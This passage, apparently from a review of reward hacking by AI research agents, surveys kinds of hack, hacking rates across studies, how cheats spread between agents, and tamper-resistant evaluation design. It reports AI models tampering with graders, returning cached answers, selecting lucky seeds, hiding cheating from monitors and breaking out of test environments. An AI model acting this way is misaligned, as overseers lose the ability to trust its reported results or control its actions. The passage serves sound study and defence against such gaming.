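| Omission | Leaves out unfavourable results | Reports the best saved version of a model when the task requires the final one |
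| Synthetic substitution | Swaps the data, model or evaluation for an easier one | Replaces the required evaluation model with a smaller one and rewrites the metric |
| Skipping the work | Submits something trivial or recycled | Presents stored predictions from earlier methods as a new method |
| Overfitting | Exploits known properties of the test data | Forces its predictions to match the known balance of classes in the test set |
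| Measurement exploit | Exploits what the scoring function measures | Returns dummy text during a speed test, raising the rate from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second |

In this list, "overfitting" means that the agent deliberately uses what it knows about the test set. Ordinary overfitting requires no such knowledge and often happens to careful people.

The categories overlap. An agent that edits the grader to keep the best seed has both hijacked the grader and left out unfavourable results. Most of the hacks in Anthropic's April study are easy to classify. Recovering labels from the server is label leakage, and reporting only the luckiest seed is omission. Running tests on the programs doesn't fit any category well, because the agent did real work and got correct labels.

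According to Li and colleagues, overfitting and measurement exploits are specific to a task, while the other six kinds of hack would work on almost any task. A reader can spot a fake results file without knowing the subject, but has to know what honest progress would look like to spot a task-specific hack. They audited the graders of 12 tasks and identified a task-specific exploit for each.

One of these tasks asks for an image classifier that can learn new classes without forgetting the old ones, and scores it by its average accuracy on the classes it has seen so far. An agent can freeze a pretrained image model, which then can't forget anything because it no longer learns, and assign each new picture to the class whose average it most resembles. This matches the accuracy of a published method. Someone who only needed a working classifier would be satisfied, as with the tests on programs,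 but a researcher would learn nothing from the result about how to prevent forgetting.

Another task is to produce a language model with the lowest possible perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, within a fixed limit on computing power. The reward stops improving at a perplexity of 18. An agent close to that figure can stop training early or freeze parts of the model, finish just under 18 and describe the result as an efficient training schedule. Saving computing power is legitimate under Li and colleagues' own definition, and this would be good engineering if the goal were to reach 18 with as little computing power as possible. But the task was to get the lowest perplexity, so the agent has stopped working on it and presented that decision as efficiency.

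### Flawed objectives and loose environments

Dharna and colleagues classify reward hacking by what the designers got wrong. In some cases the objective is flawed, so the agent can score well within the rules without doing what the designers intended. In others the objective is reasonable, but a bug or a missing restriction lets the agent bypass the challenge.

Designers fix a flawed objective by changing what they reward. In a benchmark based on the game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which grow back on some units. The agents learned to leave these units alive, let the shields recover and damage them again. Stronger security around the scoring code would not have helped, because the score counted the damage correctly. After the designers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator, a fault that needs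 to be fixed in the environment.

The speed test in the table had a flawed objective because it measured how fast the system produced text but not whether the text made sense. An agent that can edit its own grader is working in a loosely constrained environment. Some cases could go under either heading. Anthropic's server calculated the PGR correctly, but it returned such precise scores for so many submissions that agents could work out the labels. Designers could call that a missing limit on submissions or a badly designed score.

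Dharna and colleagues accept that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and constraints together define a task. Skalse and colleagues make a related point about reward tampering, where an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. A reward function could in principle penalise tampering if its inputs included the effects of that tampering, in which case the fault would lie in the objective. The distinction still helps in deciding what to repair first.

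### Selecting the luckiest run

Chance alone can inflate a score. Suppose an agent trains the same recipe with 20 different seeds, and the scores average 75% and differ only by noise, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Chance produces about that much variation on a test of 1,900 questions. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be about 76.9%.

The size of the gain follows from the bell curve. A single score has a 96.4% chance of staying below 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The chance that all 20 stay below that level is 0.964 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 48%, so the best score is slightly more likely than not to exceed it. The average of the best score is a little higher, at 1.87 standard deviations. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, this luck is worth

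1.87 / 20 ≈ 0.09

of PGR. More attempts bring more luck, but at a falling rate:

| Number of runs | Average gain of the best run (points) | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.16 |

On fresh questions, the expected score of the winning run is 75% again. In practice, part of the difference between seeds is usually real, because some runs do produce a slightly better model. This part of the gain stays with that particular model, so anyone who trains a new one with the same recipe should expect the average score.

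An agent that compares 20 different recipes and keeps the best also inflates its score through selection, but comparing recipes is ordinary research. Selection becomes gaming when the runs are not attempts to improve anything, or when the agent hides how many runs it made.

Sometimes the grader itself picks the best result. In one ResearchGym task, the agent must find a better way to split scientific text into pieces for a language model. The grader took the highest of several accuracy figures, including one for every seed, and compared it with a threshold based on a single figure. An agent that ran several seeds for good reasons would have benefited from luck without doing anything wrong.

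### What repeated use does to a test set

Correcting for luck is fairly easy if researchers fix the list of methods before they see any scores. If they test 1,000 such methods on 4,000 examples, a standard bound that Blum and Hardt give lets them be 95% sure that every score is within 3.6 percentage points of the method's true accuracy. The bound no longer applies once they use earlier scores to decide what to try next, as research agents constantly do.

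Dwork and colleagues showed how severe this overfitting can be. They created a dataset of 20,000 records, each with 10,000 attributes and a randomly assigned label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They split the records into a training half and a holdout (test) half, then simulated an analyst who kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves.

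The analyst let the holdout influence the choice of attributes, and the combined classifier then scored well on that same holdout. This was an easy mistake to make, because checking each attribute against the holdout looks like a precaution. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and testing, would not have solved the problem if the analyst had used it to check the attributes.

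The proposed remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. It compares a method's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with a little random noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

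For example, with a threshold of four points, a method that scores 76% in training and 75% on the holdout would normally get the answer 76%. If it scored 63% on the holdout instead, it would get an answer near 63% and use up part of the budget. The random noise makes it hard to work out anything about individual holdout examples.

Dwork and colleagues proved that Thresholdout's answers stay accurate, with high probability, however the analyst uses earlier ones. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, treats the cap on questions that reveal overfitting as a limitation. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false discovery. When the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a weak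 but real connection to the labels, the analyst could still find a good classifier. These tests used looser settings than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work in practice, but the proof's full guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder has the simpler goal of keeping only the best score accurate. It shows a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 0.05, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, and each time it can take only about 20 values. This limits how much the leaderboard can reveal, so someone who chooses each submission in response to it can follow only a limited number of submission sequences. The proof that the best score stays accurate applies the usual correction for multiple tests to every submission in all of these sequences.

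Blum and Hardt also compared how quickly the error can grow. On a leaderboard that shows exact scores, an attacker who makes k submissions on n test examples can create an error proportional to √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most on the order of the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the attacker's error on the ordinary leaderboard by ten but raises the Ladder's limit by only about a quarter. The worst-case error of any leaderboard is at least on the order of √(log(k)/n), which is lower than the Ladder's limit and leaves some room for improvement.

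The restriction seems to do honest competitors little harm. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a statistical test. The rankings were almost the same as the originals, and the differences were not statistically significant. They also suggest that heavily used test sets sometimes stay reliable because people unknowingly follow the Ladder's rule, checking only whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best.

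The guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder both compare a method's score on the test set with the score it would get on all data of that kind. They address overfitting and limit attempts to extract labels through the score. Both algorithms would still pass a method that counts matching answers, because its accuracy on such data is real.

Parallel agents raise another problem because the simplest version of the Ladder keeps a separate best score for each competitor and assumes that nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Nine agents that share their findings on a forum, as Anthropic's did, are in effect one competitor with nine accounts, so evaluating them with the same accuracy would take about nine times as much test data as evaluating one agent.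 Blum and Hardt offer a more cautious version that runs one Ladder for each leaderboard rank and works however many accounts a competitor has.

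## How often research agents game their scores, and what changes the rate

Published rates of reward hacking range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers counted as a hack. Most of these rates come from self-contained tasks, not research projects that last for days, so they are better evidence of what makes hacking more likely than of how often a research agent will do it.

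### Early rates for OpenAI's o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported some of the first rates of reward hacking in June 2025. METR tests how well AI models can develop software and do AI research on their own. It counted a run as reward hacking if the model tried, successfully or not, to raise its score by changing the tests or scoring code, getting hold of the reference answer, or exploiting some other loophole.

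OpenAI's model o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of machine-learning research problems, it did so in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times the HCAST rate. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. These figures are for an early version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version.

In one case, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer calculated the correct answer beforehand, then timed the program and compared its output with that answer. The program found the scorer's answer and returned it. It also switched off a step the scorer needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

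RE-Bench is closer than HCAST to the work of a research agent, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because METR looked for hacks in different ways. On RE-Bench, a suspiciously high score is a warning sign, so the researchers read the highest-scoring runs. Where they found hacking, they read every run of that group of tasks. HCAST scores can't go above 1, so a successful hack looks the same as an honest pass. For HCAST, the researchers had a language model screen the runs and then checked the ones it flagged. They tried both methods on an older model and found five hacks in total. The score check caught three of them and the language model caught four. The true HCAST rate could therefore be well above 0.7%.

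Later audits found very high rates of reward hacking on particular benchmarks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of the benchmark MirrorCode. It also cites an audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Cursor, a coding-tool company, used a language model to review the runs. The model classified 63% of the successful ones as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

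The 63% is a share of the successful runs, not of all 731. Programmers also routinely look up published fixes. In these runs, as in those where agents ran tests in Anthropic's coding task, the answers were correct but gave no evidence of the ability the researchers wanted to measure.

### Rates in 2026

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. In each task, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that the rules forbid or that falls outside the scope of the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.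 Each model had 475 runs, so these rates correspond to about 37 and 67 runs with cheating.

These rates count all attempts, successful or not. AISI treats them as lower bounds because a language model did the counting and may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, so the institute thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not just on its ability.

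*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, found much more cheating on similar tasks. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks and audited every run. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The cheating rate for these same runs depends heavily on how it is calculated. Cheats that led to a pass made up 15.4% of all runs, or 37.1% of the passes. What Kouremetis calls the propensity to cheat, which seems to include failed attempts, was 33.0%.

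The most recent rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that went online in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. Google's newer Gemini 4 models fall between 8.0% and 19.5%.

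Besides tampering with a scorer, the benchmark covers cases where an agent reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The differences between the best models are uncertain. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario only five times, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over scenarios can also hide cheating that is concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%, about the same as Opus 5.5.

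Thaman (2026) built a similar test, the Reward Hacking Benchmark, from tasks that require an agent to use several tools in sequence. The tasks contain realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby information. Exploit rates across 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

| Source | Models and tasks | What the rate counts | Rate |
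|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3, software tasks | Runs with an attempted hack | 0.7% |
| METR | o3, machine-learning research tasks | Runs with an attempted hack | About 30% |
| Thaman | 13 models, multi-step tool tasks | Exploited shortcuts | 0% to 13.9% |
| AISI | 5 models, cybersecurity tasks | Runs with attempted cheating | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis | 22 models, cybersecurity tasks | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% overall |
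| Gray Swan | 20 models, ordinary agent tasks | Runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |

### From single tasks to long research runs

None of these percentages predicts how often an agent will game its score over several days of research, partly because a research agent has many more chances to do so. If agents hacked 0.8% of attempts, each independently of the others, the chance of at least one hack in 150 attempts, roughly the number behind the best result in Anthropic's August study, would be

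1 − 0.992¹⁵⁰ ≈ 70%

In practice the attempts aren't independent. An agent that finds an exploit may use it repeatedly, which would concentrate the hacks in fewer projects.

Research agents also keep whichever attempt scores best. If one attempt in 150 is a hack and it gets the highest score, the hack rate per attempt is under 1%, but the project's main result is false. A test that gives a model one task and stops doesn't include this selection step.

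The opportunities to cheat also differ. In the UK tests, models searched the web for solutions or attacked systems outside the exercise. An agent developing a new training method often has no published answer to find, but it can pick lucky seeds or exploit patterns in the data. AISI's definition would not cover re-running a model with new seeds unless the task's rules excluded it. Yet such re-running was the most common form of cheating in Anthropic's August study, which found an overall rate of 2.4%.

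Thaman tries to approximate longer work by chaining tasks, using the length of the chain as a proxy for the length of a run. This is closer to research, though the agent still doesn't choose its own line of work. Such benchmarks could also overstate the risk, because their designers put shortcuts in every task and a real project may have fewer.

The comparisons within each study are more useful here. If changing one feature of a task changes how often agents game their scores, that feature may well matter in a research run too, even if the percentages don't carry over.

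### What the agent knows about scoring

On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the scorer easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to try. But RE-Bench tasks may be harder than HCAST tasks, and the software around the model was different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a visible scorer.

For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents in total, and registered the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid instructed agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had almost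 certainly cheated, for example by making its program return the wrong answer for that one input.

Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then added a sentence stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 agents cheated. In a comparison group without the sentence, only 4 of 68 did. (The comparison agents were nominally in teams, but they had no teammates' work to look at.)

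The agents in both groups could read the tests, so they learned nothing from the sentence about how to cheat, only about the consequences. Hiding the scoring code may still make some exploits harder, but agents can respond to a plain description of how their work will be judged, which is hard to withhold from an agent whose job is to improve a score.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Explicit prohibitions had almost no effect on o3. METR added one of four instructions to the prompt for an RE-Bench task and ran the model 20 times with each. The instructions included solving the task in the intended way and not cheating. o3 planned a hack in most runs with every version. It still hacked in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

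Across the 22 models in the Dreadnode study, prohibitions worked much better. The first prompt told models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. A harsher version listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and it cut the propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Kouremetis also found that cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the evaluation. The list of prohibited actions seems to have pushed some models towards other kinds of cheating.

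The two studies differ in models, tasks and prompts, so they don't show that newer models obey such instructions better. They do show that the effect of a prohibition varies. In Vaid's experiments, every agent received the same rule, but the share that broke it ranged from nearly none to nearly all, depending on what else the agents saw.

Prohibitions also failed to stop models from learning to hack. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on programming problems using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward came mainly from a standard testing program that a submission could manipulate, for instance by ending it before it recorded any failures. The researchers checked the results with a stricter scorer that resisted the known tricks.

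The prompts in this experiment described the tricks, and some versions prohibited them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking, but all four models learned to hack anyway. During training, their pass rate rose on the ordinary scorer but stayed near zero on the strict one, so almost all of the apparent progress was false. This is stronger evidence about training than about finished research agents, whose weights no longer change, but developers may have trained those agents in a similar way.

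### Difficulty and pressure to improve

The evidence that pressure to improve a score leads to hacking is mostly indirect. In the clearest result, Vaid showed agents the work of six honest teammates, all of whom had failed the faulty test. Of these agents, 14% cheated, although none of the code they saw contained a cheat. In teams of 7 and 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 314 agents cheated. The failures may have created pressure, or the agents may simply have learned from them that honest code would not pass.

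Something similar happened at AISI when a set-up mistake made one cybersecurity task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

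Pressure does not have the same effect on people. METR paid human testers more for higher scores on its tasks and knows of only one who hacked a task the way o3 did. The testers also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

Research agents fail most of the time, as the trials by Ning and colleagues showed. If repeated failure encourages hacking in research, as it did in Vaid's teams, agents working on hard problems would be more likely to hack for most of their working time. But honest attempts at research problems can succeed, whereas those in Vaid's experiments could not.

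### How hacks spread between agents

Seeing another agent's hack had the largest effect. In one experiment, Vaid put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds and gave each team a shared record of the code that members had submitted in the previous round. The record marked each submission as accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the visible tests. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty but the instructions explained how acceptance worked. In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

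Some other models also copied cheats. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% when it contained none. For gpt-5.6-terra, the rates were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid proposes two explanations, that an accepted cheat acts as permission or that it simply shows agents a method that works. To separate them, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only how the record described it. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% cheated. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% did. Approval clearly affects the rate, but 68% despite an explicit penalty suggests that seeing the method does too.

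Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them either. An AI reviewer read every submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw these cheats in the record also cheated.

Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not yet show the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it did.

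Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record did not mark any code as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The spread of cheating evidently depends heavily on the task, so a rate from one programming problem is weak evidence about the rate on another.

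Hu and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. They took code written by two of the models that had learned to hack in training and gave it to 14 other models as reference material, rather than planting a cheat themselves. The reference code was written for different problems, so the other models could copy an approach but not an answer. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the ordinary scorer and failed the strict one.

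Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 51.5% of its submissions when given three references from one of the hacking models, and in 84.9% when given ten. Claude Opus 5 hacked in 15% to 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. The hack that spread most easily was a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass and looked like part of an ordinary test setup. A bare command to end the program early spread less, perhaps because it had no obvious connection with the problem. Some models may also have avoided a hack because they couldn't work out how to use it, so a low rate doesn't always indicate good behaviour.

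Hu and colleagues then asked whether a hack would persist after the model that introduced it had left. In a simplified version of their analysis, a small share x of the submissions that pass the scorer are hacks, and each new agent reads k of them. The chance that it reads a hack is about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent copies a hack it has read, and u the probability that an agent solves the problem honestly. Among the next generation of passing submissions, the share of hacks is then roughly

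kθx / u

so it changes by a factor of kθ/u each time. With five references, a 5% chance of copying and a 50% chance of an honest solution, the factor is 5 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.5, and the hack dies out. If the problems are so hard that only 10% of agents solve them honestly, the factor is 2.5 and the hack spreads, even though agents are no more inclined to copy it. The experiments fit this pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the hacks on the full set of problems, while on hard problems the hacks persisted in several chains of agents. In some chains, the comments justifying the hack also became more persuasive as agents passed the code on.

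Anthropic's research agents shared their findings and scores on a forum, which resembles Vaid's record in the most important ways. A post about a hacked method describes how to do it, and the high score beside it works like a mark of acceptance. Disqualifying the entry later may be too late for agents that have already read it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before the work is accepted. It is not yet known whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

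More reassuringly, Vaid found that cheating carried over less when a fresh agent took over. When both problems came in the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on the second 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The agents in Anthropic's August study started each attempt in a fresh session with a memory file, which might limit the habit in the same way. But they also returned to the same forum and research problem, where an earlier hack would still be available and would still work.

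Agents on a research forum would probably game their scores less often than Vaid's teams did, because they can also make honest progress and post about it. The forum also helps agents build on each other's good ideas, and closing it would make that harder.

### Reward-seeking and the meaning of a low rate

METR's scores had no effect on o3's training, so raising them earned the model no reward. METR takes the hacking as evidence that o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating was rewarded, and then did the same on similar tasks. Thaman found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, hacked more often than its sibling DeepSeek-V3. This supports METR's explanation, although a single pair of models can't establish how general the effect is.

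A model might learn one narrow trick from such training, such as ending a test program early, and use it only where it fits. Or it might learn a broader aim, to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model would look for new exploits in settings unlike its training. It would also do honest work whenever it predicted that this would score best, so on a well-designed task nobody could tell it apart from a model that aimed to do what people asked.

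Some of o3's behaviour fits the broader description. On one task, it often assumed it could access the answers to a set of programming problems and wrote code to read them, although no such answers existed. It also had enough information about what people wanted. After it had planned the hack on the graphics-processor task, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

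Agents in Vaid's experiments cheated more when a sentence told them that code which passes the visible tests would be accepted, but this result is harder to interpret. A reward-seeking agent would respond this way, but so might an agent that wanted to follow instructions and took the sentence as a sign that the people in charge didn't mind cheating. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance of earlier cheats as a reason to copy them, which is compatible with both explanations.

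The broader tendency is more worrying because it may extend beyond scores. According to Faisal, separate Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious forms of misalignment.

Reward-seeking also makes a low rate of hacking ambiguous. A model may hack rarely because its developer trained it to care about the task, or because it has become good at guessing when a grader will catch it. Suppose a model is willing to cheat on 40% of tasks, but only if it believes that nobody will read its code. If it believes this in 2% of safety-test scenarios, its measured rate is 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.8%. If it believes this half the time during an unattended research project, it cheats on 20% of its tasks. A model that would cheat on 0.8% of tasks whether or not anyone was watching would get the same test result. Asking the model doesn't resolve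 this, since AISI found that models don't reliably admit to cheating.

Developers could produce the wrong kind of improvement without meaning to. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking in training also rewards hacks that the monitor can't detect. It prefers fixing the scorer each time someone finds an exploit, and advises looking more carefully for subtle hacking if the blatant kind disappears. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train a model to memorise the right behaviour, but a model could still guess that it is in a test.

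A better check is to change what the model believes about the grader without changing the task or the rules. If the model cheats more often after learning that the grader accepts cheats, its good behaviour depended at least partly on the grader. Vaid's experiments come close to this. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat even when the record showed that the system had accepted a cheat, which would be surprising if the model were only aiming for acceptance. But the problems contained an obvious contradiction, and the instructions offered an explicit way to report it. A capable model could have recognised the problems as a test of honesty and concluded that the grader would reward reporting the fault.

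## Evaluations that agents cannot tamper with, and what they still miss

Developers can rely less on an agent's good behaviour if they build evaluations that it can't tamper with. Such an evaluation has integrity: the agent can neither alter the scorer nor reach the answers. It may still lack validity, in which case a high score doesn't show that the agent met the intended goal. In the spam-filter example, locking away the labels and the scoring script would stop an agent from copying the answers, but a filter that blocks all weekend mail could still score well.

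NIST, the US government's standards agency, wrote in late 2025 that an evaluation must capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the model. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better.

### Locking the scorer and the test data

Machine-learning projects often keep the scoring script in the same folder as the code the agent edits. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested what happens when developers lock the scorer, the test data, both or neither. They call these set-ups trust regimes and tried them on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

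| Trust regime | Stops scorer edits from changing the score | Stops training code from reading test data |
|---|---|---|
| mutable | No | No |
| evalhashlock | Yes | No |
| train_deny | No | Yes |
| full_locked | Yes | Yes |

Under evalhashlock, the agent can still edit the scoring script, but the edit doesn't change the score because the system calculates it with a clean copy stored elsewhere. The system also records the edit by checking the script's hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does. Under train_deny, training code that tries to open a test file gets an error.

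A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating 120 times for each regime and model. Each attack succeeded every time unless the regime blocked it, and then it always failed. This confirms that the locks work and that developers need both, but because the script always attacks, the test doesn't measure how often agents would cheat on their own.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents with an ordinary instruction to improve the score. In runs with an unlocked scorer, the agents edited it half of the time. They never read the test data during training. The 50% is a poor estimate of how often research agents cheat, partly because the agents used TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen1.5-7B, which are far weaker than the models that now do research. The figure also pools two types of agent that ran equally often, and the paper gives no separate rates, so one type could have edited the scorer every time and the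 other never. The researchers also counted any edit to the scoring script as an attempt to cheat, even if the model changed that file by mistake.

Locking the scorer increased the median running time of these agents by about 25% to 31%, which is modest given that it removes a whole class of hacks. The system can still miss a file that the agent opens through a separate program, and the tests don't cover agents that break out of their environment.

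*BenchShield* (2026) argues that an evaluation's integrity depends on the whole interaction that produces the score, including everything the agent could see or change. It draws on more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks and reports at least one episode of reward hacking in 69% of the runs it adjudicated. The cheating typically began after some legitimate work. The 69% would overstate the general rate if the adjudicated runs were more suspicious than the rest.

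Securing a scorer can take several rounds of attack and repair. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built 69 long programming tasks and attacked their own scorers during development. In one attack, a background process overwrote the file that held the score. In another, a program read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 tests. The researchers now grade the agent's work in a separate container, under an account that can't read the answers or write the score, and they end all the agent's processes before calculating the result.

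Some attacks did not tamper with the scorer. In one task, which asks for faster encryption code, a program stored its outputs and returned them when an input was repeated. It ran one function 194 times as fast as the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The timer was accurate, but the program was fast only because the test repeated its inputs. The researchers fixed this by changing the input on every timed call.

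Honest agents can also pass tests without doing the job. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web-page layout program that passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Only two public tests covered that kind of layout, while 22 hidden tests did. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden tests may miss some behaviour too.

Hidden tests don't help much in detecting cheating either. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that they improved detection only minimally on programming problems, where a language model judge was already highly effective in clear cases.

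### The design of Anthropic's August study

Anthropic's August 2026 study used both protections against tampering and several measures to make the score more valid. Chen and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to fix, one at a time, in open models with about two to seven billion parameters. The agents had up to 48 hours for each failure and could change the training method and data, but could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

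Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into complying with a harmful request, and the benchmarks for them used three kinds of disguise: an added string of text, a role-play persona and a reworded request. A model that had only learned to spot role-play would do badly on the other two. Using several benchmarks follows the advice Anthropic gave after the April study.

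For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 of the gap. This is the same formula as PGR, with the untrained model in place of the weak teacher and a perfect score as the ceiling.

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on the third. The ordinary average is

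(0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.6

but the geometric mean is

∛(0.9 × 0.9 × 0) = 0

Closing 0.1 of the gap on the third benchmark would raise the geometric mean to 0.43, so an agent gains most by improving its weakest result. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, the best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, which implies that it closed less than 10% of the gap on the third.

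The agents submitted trained models instead of lists of predictions. This prevented the April study's trick of changing one answer and watching the score, because the agents never saw the test questions and could not easily change a model's answer to just one of them. The researchers also held out a benchmark for each failure. They did not tell the agents which benchmark it was, and they kept its data under a separate user account, where the agents could not read it.

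File permissions could not block the agents' access to all benchmark data, because many benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web. So a monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, checked the code for each method before training and rejected any method that used benchmark data or the outputs of a larger model. The evaluator scored only approved code, and any edited code needed approval again.

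Another monitor compared the code with the short paper in which the agent described its method, and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. The researchers froze each paper before the results came in so that the agent could not invent a rationale afterwards. A later check still flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, though none of them became a reported result.

To catch fixes that damaged a model, the researchers tested general knowledge with MMLU, school maths with GSM8K and the ability to follow precise instructions with IFEval. They rejected a trained model if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's.

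### Results on benchmarks and audits

The agents improved the score on all ten failures, though by very different amounts.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
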